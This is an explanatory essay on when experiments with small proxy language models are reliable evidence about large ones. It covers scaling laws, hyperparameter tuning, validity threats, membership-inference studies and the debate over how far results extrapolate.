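# Using Small-Model Experiments as Evidence About Large Models

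## What a small-model proxy is and what can go wrong with it

A proxy model is a small model that researchers train or study in place of a larger one, the target model, because experiments on the larger one cost too much. Companies that build language models use proxies to decide which text to train on, how to structure the network and how to set up training. Academic researchers use them to study models they could never afford to train. Both groups apply findings from the small model to the large one, and sometimes those findings are false for the large model.

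### One question at two sizes

Suppose a team is about to train a model with 90 billion parameters and wants to know whether adding mathematical text to the training data will improve its reasoning. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Training software feeds the model text in tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

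The direct test would be to train the large model once with the mathematical text and once without it, but that would take too much compute. The usual estimate of training compute, used in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a manual from the open-source AI company Hugging Face, describes a standard test model with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is roughly 140,000 times less compute, and the run takes a day and a half on eight high-end chips. So the team trains 1-billion-parameter models with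 and without the mathematical text, compares their scores on a reasoning benchmark, and uses the result to decide whether to include the text in the large run.

A single small run uses little compute, but developers do so many that the total is large. While building SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face used 161,280 chip-hours on test runs and debugging, compared with 276,480 on the main run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

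Chance also affects the team's results. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different model from the same setup. To measure this effect, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten that differed only in their starting parameters and ten that differed only in data order. Scores also vary within a single run. Across the last 30 saved copies of 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a test of school science, ranged over 1.7 percentage points. If mathematical text raises a score by one point in one pair of runs, the team has learned very little, because chance could account for the difference.

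The choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, can also make a small-model comparison misleading. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one, and both rates were typical choices. A team that compares two datasets at a single learning rate may therefore be measuring which dataset suits that rate.

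### The quantity the team wants

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition that makes the gap between the two models easy to see. A training recipe, written ψ, is everything controllable about how a model is trained: architecture, data, hyperparameters, seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, and an outcome, y, is whatever the researcher cares about. The treatment effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

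τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

E stands for the average over chance variation, and ∅ for leaving the recipe unchanged. If 90-billion-parameter models would average 62 points on the benchmark with the mathematical text and 58 without it, τ is 4 points.

The small runs estimate a different quantity, τ(a, y; ψ′), where ψ′ is the scaled-down recipe. The definition does not guarantee that the two are equal. König and colleagues state the equality as an assumption that the researcher has to defend. Training more small models gives a more precise estimate of the effect at 1 billion parameters, but it does not show whether the effect is the same at 90 billion.

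Most teams don't need an effect to be exactly the same in the small and large models. If the effect changes with size in a regular way, a researcher can fit a formula to results from several small sizes (a scaling law) and extend it upward. A team choosing between two datasets only needs the sign of the difference between them to be right. Wang and colleagues require only that the dataset that performs better in the proxy also performs better in the large model once engineers have tuned the large model's hyperparameters for each dataset.

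Meta had a case similar to the team's in 2024. Its engineers added training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH, in the last phase of training, when the learning rate falls to zero. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model's gains were negligible. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this to the larger model's existing reasoning ability, which meant it didn't need these specific training examples. The larger model may also have had little room to improve on GSM8k, where its final version scores 96.8%, but that explanation is less convincing for MATH, where it scores 73.8%. Benchmark questions are narrower than mathematical text in general. Still, anyone who had looked only at the 8-billion-parameter model would have wrongly expected a large benefit for the 405-billion-parameter one.

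### Replacing the model, the treatment or the outcome

A smaller model is one of several kinds of proxy a researcher can use. König and colleagues distinguish proxy models from proxy treatments and proxy outcomes, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

An experiment with a proxy model tests the same change and measures it the same way as a full-scale experiment, but in a smaller training run, which can have fewer parameters or fewer tokens. For many SmolLM3 tests, Hugging Face kept all 3 billion parameters but trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion.

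Researchers using a proxy treatment keep the model at full size but make a change that takes less compute than the one they want to study. Adding mathematical text to pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, means training the model again from scratch. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, takes far less compute. The team could fine-tune an existing 90-billion-parameter model on mathematics and treat the result as a hint about pretraining, but it would be testing a different change from the one it wants to understand.

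A proxy outcome replaces one measurement with another, most often a task score with loss. Loss can give a clearer signal in small models. Koh and colleagues tracked a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that its accuracy was noisy and tended to fall as training went on, while its loss on the reference answers improved smoothly. But on benchmarks whose reference answers were unlike the model's training text, loss was at least as noisy as accuracy. Loss can also be lower without the model being more capable. Hugging Face points out that this happens when a model is trained on Wikipedia instead of web pages, because the next token in Wikipedia is easier to guess.

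### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences to sort out what each substitution puts at risk. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable or an accident of a few runs. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the effect. If the runs with mathematical text also used a newer version of the code, the newer code may have caused the improvement. External validity concerns whether a real effect in one recipe also holds in the recipe the claim is about. Construct validity concerns whether the experiment's treatment and outcome are the ones in the question.

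Proxy models do well on the first two kinds of validity. They need little enough compute to be trained repeatedly with many seeds, and the researcher controls both sides of the comparison. Their weakness is external validity, because a result at 1 billion parameters may not hold at 90 billion. Proxy treatments and proxy outcomes can be used with the full-size model, so they mainly threaten construct validity. The researcher may have measured the effect of a different change, or the effect on a different outcome.

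The formal condition is again that τ must stay exactly the same when a proxy replaces the real treatment or outcome. Taken literally, this is too strict for outcomes. Loss and benchmark accuracy have different units, so an effect on one cannot equal an effect on the other. In practice, researchers want the two to move together, so Koh and colleagues look for the small-model measure that correlates best with the large model's score.

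The clearest example of a misleading proxy treatment in König and colleagues comes from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers score such attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Because pretraining is expensive, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the sensitive texts, in several passes, and use the leakage they find as a guide to leakage from pretraining, where the model is typically trained on each text once.

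Membership inference attacks get very different AUCs on pretraining data and fine-tuning data, even on the same model. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) measured AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53 on single sentences and paragraphs from the pretraining data of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data is public. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had already found attacks barely better than guessing in most settings, on models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most attacks on Pythia-6.9B exceed 0.8 after fine-tuning. A developer who assumed the 0.8 applied to pretraining data might give up performance for protection that the model hardly needs.

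It is less clear why fine-tuning leaks more. König and colleagues emphasize repetition, and add that a model tends to forget data from early in pretraining. Repetition cannot fully explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues see significant leakage after a single pass. Another reason, according to Puerto and colleagues, is that fine-tuning datasets are small, so each example has more influence on the model.

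Pretrained models do leak some information about which texts they were trained on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used an attack that needs much more compute because it trains many comparison models. It succeeded on pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters, though with AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto and colleagues reached 0.94 by pooling the evidence from 500 scientific papers at a time. So the leak from pretraining is real, but fine-tuning studies exaggerate it. The 0.8 figure is sound for the question Zhang and colleagues asked, which was about fine-tuned models. It becomes a proxy, and a poor one, only when someone applies it to pretraining.

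### Errors, and the purpose of a run

A proxy model can mislead by showing an effect that is absent or reversed in the target (a false alarm), like the GSM8k gain at 8 billion parameters, or by failing to show an effect that the target has (a missed effect). Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters scored at chance on reasoning tests, including GSM8k. If the team uses such a test on its 1-billion-parameter models, it may see no difference between the two datasets, no matter how much the mathematical text would help at 90 billion.

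Missed effects are harder to catch, because a team that sees no benefit in the small model rarely does the large run that would reveal the mistake. Hugging Face advises that a change that hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one, while one that helps needs longer testing. This is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it can lead a team to discard a change that harms small models and helps large ones.

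When a team has many options to rank, a useful summary is decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of options that the proxy puts in the same order as the target. Random guessing would score about 50%. Heineman and colleagues use decision accuracy to judge which benchmarks can guide choices among 25 training datasets.

How far to trust a small run also depends on its purpose. A debugging run checks that the code, data and measurements work. A search run helps the team choose among options and decide what to try next. In an evidential run, the team tests a claim using a design it fixed beforehand, and reports the result whatever it is. Suppose a team tries twelve proportions of mathematical text in the training data and keeps the one that scores best. Part of that score is probably luck, because picking the highest score favors lucky runs. Retraining the winning mixture and the baseline with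 new seeds, under a plan written in advance, would give a fairer estimate of the difference between them.

These experiments have no standard names. Engineers use "smoke test" and "dry run" for debugging, and "ablation" for a small comparison that changes one thing at a time. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that people often call the experiments before a final training run "derisking runs". *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, describes "diagnostic pilots", and no released model descends from them. More statistical papers tend to use names that separate exploratory work from the runs that count as evidence. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) separates an "exploratory pass" from a "confirmation" on fresh cases and never pools the two, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses different seeds for its "development"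 and "formal" rounds.

The name given to a run can be misleading. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) describes an "exploratory analysis" whose protocol the researchers froze before running it, which makes it closer to an evidential run than the name suggests. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents, avoids this problem by listing each kind of run with the conclusion it supports. A "fixture smoke" run with a substitute agent shows only that the test environment is internally consistent, and acceptance requires a "live end-to-end" run on a fixed set of scenarios.

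Researchers disagree about how much a small training run can establish. One view is that small models do predict large ones if researchers tune them thoroughly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning for much of the method's bad reputation. A second view is that only a run at the target scale can show what happens at that scale, because, as König and colleagues argue, proxy runs alone cannot show that their results carry over. A third is that a result at 1 billion parameters is good evidence about models of that size, but researchers need further runs before extending it to 90 billion.

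## The view that well-tuned small models predict large ones

Lourie and colleagues base their case for well-tuned small models on the observation that, for a fixed recipe, pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. If small models lie on the same curve as large ones, a team can extend the curve to predict loss at the size it cares about.

### The scaling law for loss

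The most widely used formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, gives the loss L of a model with p parameters and d training tokens:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

The constant ε is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly from what came before. The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and η/d^κ is the extra loss from having limited data. The constants ζ and η set the size of these terms, and the exponents ι and κ set how fast they shrink as p and d grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from runs that vary p and d.

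An example with invented round numbers shows how the extrapolation works. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a team already knows that both exponents are 1/3, so that a penalty halves whenever parameters or tokens grow eightfold. The team trains three small models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 216 million | 3.5 |
| 8 million | 1.728 billion | 3.0 |
| 64 million | 1.728 billion | 2.5 |

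The two 8-million-parameter models differ only in data. Eight times as many tokens halved the data penalty and lowered the loss by 0.5, so the penalty must have fallen from 1.0 to 0.5. The two models with 1.728 billion tokens differ only in parameters, and by the same reasoning the parameter penalty fell from 1.0 to 0.5. That leaves an irreducible error of 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now the team wants to predict the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens. Both numbers are 15.6 times those of the 64-million-parameter run. The cube root of 15.6 is 2.5, so each penalty shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, and the predicted loss is 1.9. The target run would take 244 times as much compute as the largest run the team has done.

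The team can also use the formula to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Compute is proportional to p times d, so on a fixed budget a bigger model must train on fewer tokens. When the two exponents are equal, the best plan is to raise parameters and tokens at the same rate, so 100 times the compute allows ten times as many of each. With the best allocation, the loss above ε is proportional to c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)), where c is compute. In the example this is c^(−1/6), so halving the distance to the irreducible error takes 64 times as much compute.

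### Why the first laws disagreed

The two most influential studies of scaling gave different advice about how to split compute between parameters and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Developers who followed this advice built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate.

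Lourie and colleagues recount how later researchers traced the disagreement to whether the studies counted the embedding table (which turns each token into a list of numbers) as part of the model's size, how long they warmed up the learning rate at the start of training, and how they tuned hyperparameters at each size. All of these choices matter most in small models. The embedding table makes up a larger share of a small model's parameters, and a warm-up of fixed length takes up more of a short run.

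So researchers made choices that mostly distorted their small runs, and the distortion then affected how others built large models. A 2025 survey of the field found many scaling laws hard to reproduce and judged laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable.

### Finding the law in tiny models

Lourie and colleagues set out to show that tuning explains most of this bad record. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked the fits on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried many hyperparameter configurations and used the best ones for the fit.

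With 4 configurations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, poorly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable fit. A clear law appeared at 64 configurations, but it extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate one only with 256. They judged all four fits against the best configurations from the entire search.

Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared. The researchers counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law. Retuning for every combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate over the course of training cut it by 98%, but the researchers could recognize the curve even without that step. The finding on parameter counts fits the history of the 2020 and 2022 laws. A different count can leave the predicted loss almost unchanged and still shift the exponents enough to change the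 advice on how to split compute.

A search this wide takes little compute at these sizes. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single chip. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at 34 million parameters therefore takes a quarter of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run, and trying them at 4 million takes less than half a percent.

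Given these results, if a team tries only a handful of learning rates on small models and gets scattered outcomes, the cause may be bad tuning rather than small models being uninformative.

### Why small models are harder to tune

To measure how hard tuning is, Lourie and colleagues drew configurations at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. (Bits per character is a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is cut into tokens.) At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration, a team would need 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger one. Even this target is loose, because two good architectures may differ by less than 0.1 bits. That helps explain why an accurate law took hundreds of configurations.

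The researchers explain the change by how loss varies near the best configuration, where only some combinations of hyperparameters have much effect. They call the number of independent combinations that matter the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. In their experiments, γ fell to about one as models grew. By their estimate, the expected gap to the best loss after M random tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Doubling the number of tries therefore cuts the gap to a quarter when γ is 1, while the same improvement takes sixteen times as many tries when γ is 4.

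Sensitivity depends on data as well as parameters. Increasing either one did little to close the gap between typical and best configurations when the other was small, but nearly eliminated it when the other was already large. One intuition, which the researchers credit to Anthropic's AI model Claude, is that any decent configuration would reach the irreducible error with unlimited parameters and data. Differences between configurations would then have to disappear as models grow.

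They could not turn this into a rule for predicting the best settings at a new size. They tried many formulas for how the loss surface changes with scale, but none captured the finer details, and it was hard to improve on assuming that the surface doesn't change. They therefore tuned each size separately.

### Carrying hyperparameters to a larger model

Nobody can try 256 configurations at the size of a commercial model, so a team has to base its settings on those of smaller models. König and colleagues note that the best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so copying the settings unchanged can fail.

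Part of the reason is that each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. With the optimizers that most language-model developers use, one training step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. If a layer has 16 times as many inputs, the same step can change the sum by 16 times as much. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make a wide one unstable.

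Maximal update parametrization, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts a network's setup and training for its width. For Adam and similar optimizers, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the network has widened, and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. One training step then changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. If a learning rate of 0.016 works best for hidden layers 256 units wide, the rule gives 0.001 for layers 16 times as wide (4,096 units). Later versions extend the method to networks with more layers.

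Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, leave the network as it is and fit a scaling law to the settings. They find the best learning rate at several small sizes and extend the trend to the target size.

Lourie and colleagues observe that many of these methods work reasonably well. They suggest this is because large models are less sensitive to configuration than small ones, so a configuration tuned carefully in a small model needs only slight adjustment. They therefore recommend searching thoroughly at small sizes, where runs take little compute and tuning matters most, then scaling up with simple rules. However, they did not test maximal update parametrization, and say that sensitivity might change differently with size under it. Tuning also still matters in larger models. At 134 million parameters, nearly three-quarters of random configurations missed the 0.1-bit target.

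### From loss to capability

Predicting loss is useful only if a model with lower loss is also more capable. For this, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining data and loss have the same capabilities. The finding held across changes in model size, hyperparameters, architecture and even the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues call it the perplexity–capability correspondence. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which equals log-perplexity.

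Because of this correspondence, a researcher who wants to improve a model does not have to predict its benchmark scores, many of which change erratically with size. If one architecture reaches every level of loss with less compute than another, it also reaches every capability with less compute.

OpenAI has described a looser version of the same pattern in its own models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (November 2026), gives their log-perplexity on code kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level. The models did not share a recipe or a dataset, and many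 other things improved over the same years, so this record is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

The correspondence also applies only to models just after pretraining. Companies then train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, addresses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. He writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

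Models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, lists pretraining losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

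None of this contradicts Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose claim is about pretraining. But a team that picks an architecture by its pretraining loss also assumes that the model with the lower loss will still be better after reinforcement learning, and a scaling law for loss is no evidence of that.

### A test on a question with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on the question of where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Almost all language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of blocks that each add the result of their computation to their input. Normalization layers rescale the numbers to keep them in a workable range. The original 2017 design normalized after the addition (post-norm), which made training delicate. In 2018 Baevski and Auli moved the normalization to before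 each block's computation (pre-norm). An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for machine translation with plenty of data. The debate ended in 2020, when Xiong and colleagues showed theoretically that pre-norm gives training a better start.

Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep networks, which take more compute to train. The researchers still used small models to study the question. They trained 1,535 models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as four or five training runs of a billion-parameter model. They fitted each architecture's scaling law to the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest.

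Before comparing the laws, they checked the assumptions behind the method. If a search has come close to the best configuration, the best losses should follow the noisy quadratic distribution. The best pre-norm losses fit it readily, but for post-norm only the very best runs did. As the models grew, good configurations became much more common for pre-norm but only slightly more common for post-norm, where many runs stayed stuck at a worse loss. On several simple tasks, including a set of easy school science questions, models with equal loss had similar accuracy regardless of architecture. Failing such a check would also have been informative, since it usually points to a problem with the hyperparameters, the model or the code.

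The results of extrapolating the scaling laws depended on how the researchers treated irreducible error. Post-norm overtook pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had tested when they allowed each architecture its own irreducible error, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed the same value for both. They chose pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune at every step.

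That is the answer the field had reached, and the search had if anything favored post-norm, which got about four times as many configurations at the two smaller sizes. But the researchers already knew the right answer when they decided which evidence to trust. A team with an open question would have to choose between two conflicting extrapolations without knowing the answer.

### How far the evidence reaches

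The largest model in these experiments has 268 million parameters, about 1/1,500 as many as the largest Llama 3. It is only eight times larger than the biggest model used for the fit. A scaling law that is accurate over that range could still fail for larger models.

König and colleagues cite some evidence from larger models, where DeepSeek's researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies that took 1,000 times less compute. If parameters and data shrink by the same factor, such a proxy would have about 2 billion parameters, well above the sizes that Lourie and colleagues studied. The two results support the same kind of law in different ranges, but neither covers a jump from 34 million parameters to 67 billion.

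Small errors also grow with the distance of extrapolation, as the invented example shows. Suppose chance raises the loss of the 64-million-parameter model from 2.50 to 2.52. The same arithmetic then gives an irreducible error of 1.54 instead of 1.50. At 64 billion parameters and 1.728 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.638, but the true loss is 1.600. The error has nearly doubled, from 0.02 to 0.038, while the two penalties together have shrunk to 0.1. A team comparing two architectures whose true losses differed by 0.02 at that size could easily pick the worse one.

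Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. They fitted several independent laws, each to 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near those sizes but diverged beyond them, because their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. A team that compares two architectures by extrapolating far enough is comparing two poor estimates of irreducible error. Larger models do not remove this uncertainty, since OpenAI does not know the irreducible error of its own test text.

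The researchers recommend trusting a scaling law mainly near the data it was fitted to. They advise against simply choosing the architecture with the lowest extrapolated loss, and they prefer a few well-separated sizes to many similar ones. They also worked out how to divide a compute budget among sizes to minimize the expected error at the target size. Mistakes at the smallest and largest sizes tilt the fitted line most, so those sizes should get the most careful tuning relative to the compute each run uses. The researchers have not yet tried this plan in practice.

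This makes their position more modest than the claim that small models predict large ones. A well-tuned set of small models can show which of two architectures is better over the sizes tested, whether the difference is growing, and whether tuning is getting easier. Its estimate of the loss of a model thousands of times larger is much less certain.

The method also cannot be used to compare datasets. Models with equal loss may differ in capability if they were pretrained on different data, because some text, such as Wikipedia's, is easier to predict. König and colleagues cite several studies finding that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same. So the method cannot show whether a 90-billion-parameter model would reason better if trained on more mathematical text. Small models may still rank datasets correctly, but that needs separate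 evidence, which Lourie and colleagues leave to future work.

### When the recipe changes

A scaling law describes one training recipe at different model sizes. Developers keep changing their recipes, and OpenAI's loss record shows how quickly a trend can go out of date.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to the 0.76 of the model that did groundbreaking mathematics would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

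These lines show loss against time, so they are not scaling laws. Under a scaling law with fixed constants, the decline would normally slow down. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and the irreducible error shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For the decline to speed up this much, compute must have grown much faster than before, the training recipe must have improved, or the measurements must be flawed.

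OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more detailed guess, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, and used spare compute for a series of larger runs. If so, both the recipe and the compute changed within a few months.

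Some people also doubt the measurements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, each harder to predict, so without a correction, progress before 2026 could look slower than it was. The tokenizer change could not by itself explain a steep fall that began two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement, and the amount of held-out text is small, but thezvi doubts that this explains the shape.

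Researchers can bring recipe changes into a scaling law by treating them as extra compute. If a new recipe reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, it counts as tripling a run's effective compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three a year. In the invented example, a threefold gain in effective compute would lower the billion-parameter model's predicted loss from 1.90 to 1.83.

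Such estimates are very rough. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to recipes improving by anywhere from less than 50% to 64-fold in a year.

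Supporters of small-scale experiments reply that small runs need so little compute that a team can fit a new law whenever it changes the recipe, then compare the two recipes. This works if the new recipe's advantage already shows in small models. Some improvements do little at small scale, or even make results worse, and become valuable only as compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In its invented numbers, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Hugging Face's standard billion-parameter test run is near the bottom of that range. A team testing at that size might see a gain too small to separate from noise and drop a change that would have cut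 the compute for its large model by three-quarters.

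## The view that only the target scale settles the matter

A team that adopts a change for a 90-billion-parameter model because it helped at 1 billion parameters is assuming that it will also help at the larger size. On the strictest view of proxy models, only an experiment at 90 billion parameters can justify that assumption. The main argument for this view comes from König and colleagues, who do not hold it themselves. Its supporters can also point to behaviours that small models lack, and to methods that work only on the small model where researchers developed them.

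### Why small models cannot certify themselves

Spelled out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The team's claim is about the effect of a change on the target model.
2. Small runs measure the effect of that change on small models.
3. A small-model effect is evidence about the target only if the effect stays the same as models grow, or changes along a known curve.
4. Whether it does so depends on how large models behave, and small runs include no large models.
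5. Small runs alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show that their results carry over. Somebody has to run an experiment at a larger scale.

Philosophers of science have described the same problem in animal testing. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains it using the philosopher Daniel Steel's running example of aflatoxin, a cancer-causing toxin made by moulds. Toxicologists want to use rats to learn how the toxin affects humans. But to know that rats are a good guide, they would already need to know how it affects humans, and then they would not need the rats. For the team, the equivalent would be having results from two 90-billion-parameter runs, one with the change and one without, which would make the small runs unnecessary.

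Justifying a small-model experiment is circular only if the team needs the very result it is trying to predict, and it may need less. A developer that has tested earlier changes at both sizes knows how often the two sizes agreed, and can use that record to judge a new small-model result. König and colleagues accept such a record, along with supporting theory, as a way to defend a proxy. The evidence still includes large-model results, but from earlier projects.

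How much this helps depends on how good the record is. König and colleagues consider it good for pretraining loss and less dependable for other outcomes. For choices about training data, Wang and colleagues found relatively few studies that systematically examine when proxy results carry over. Theoretical work is even scarcer, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Gu and colleagues that the best ratio of factual text to web text can shift significantly between a small model and a large one.

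### What a trend across several sizes adds

Khosrowi points out in *What's successful extrapolation* that people use "extrapolation" both for extending a trend past the data and for applying a finding from one domain to another, such as an effect measured in one population to a different population. A team with results only at 1 billion parameters is limited to the second kind, because it needs results at several sizes to look for a trend.

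Suppose the team tests the mathematical text at four sizes and finds that the benefit shrinks from 4 points at 125 million parameters to 2.5 points at 1 billion. It could fit a straight line, in which the benefit drops by half a point each time the model doubles in size, or it could assume that the benefit shrinks by the same proportion with each doubling.

| Parameters | Benefit on the straight line | Benefit with proportional shrinkage |
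|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 250 million | 3.50 | 3.42 |
| 500 million | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 90 billion | −0.75 | 0.90 |

The trend already provides some evidence. A team that had tested only the 1-billion-parameter model would have expected a gain of 2.5 points at 90 billion, and both curves predict a lower result. But the curves differ by at most 0.08 points at the four sizes tested, far less than the chance variation in most benchmarks, and at 90 billion parameters one predicts that the text helps while the other predicts that it harms.

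Researchers can test a curve by leaving some model sizes out of the fit. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking a fitted loss law against held-out sizes and repeated seeds before using it to plan a larger run. If the errors drift in one direction as models grow, the slope or the floor of the curve is changing. Lourie and colleagues ran this kind of check with their 268-million-parameter models.

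Even when a law passes, its forecasts become less certain farther from the pilot runs, as the earlier loss example showed. An error of 0.01 in the exponent puts the predicted loss above the floor off by about 5% at 100 times the compute, and by about 10% at 10,000 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* illustrates this with an uncertainty band that widens with distance. The band assumes that the floor is known and that the power law continues to hold. Supporters of the strict view doubt the second assumption. If the curve bends beyond the largest pilot run, the true value can fall well outside the band.

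A good fit at small sizes therefore cannot prove that a trend continues, but the argument does not rule out inference from the trend or require an experiment at the full target size. König and colleagues ask for experiments "at a larger scale", which could mean an intermediate scale. In the invented example, the two curves are 0.56 points apart at 8 billion parameters, so a team that repeated its runs often enough at that size could begin to tell them apart.

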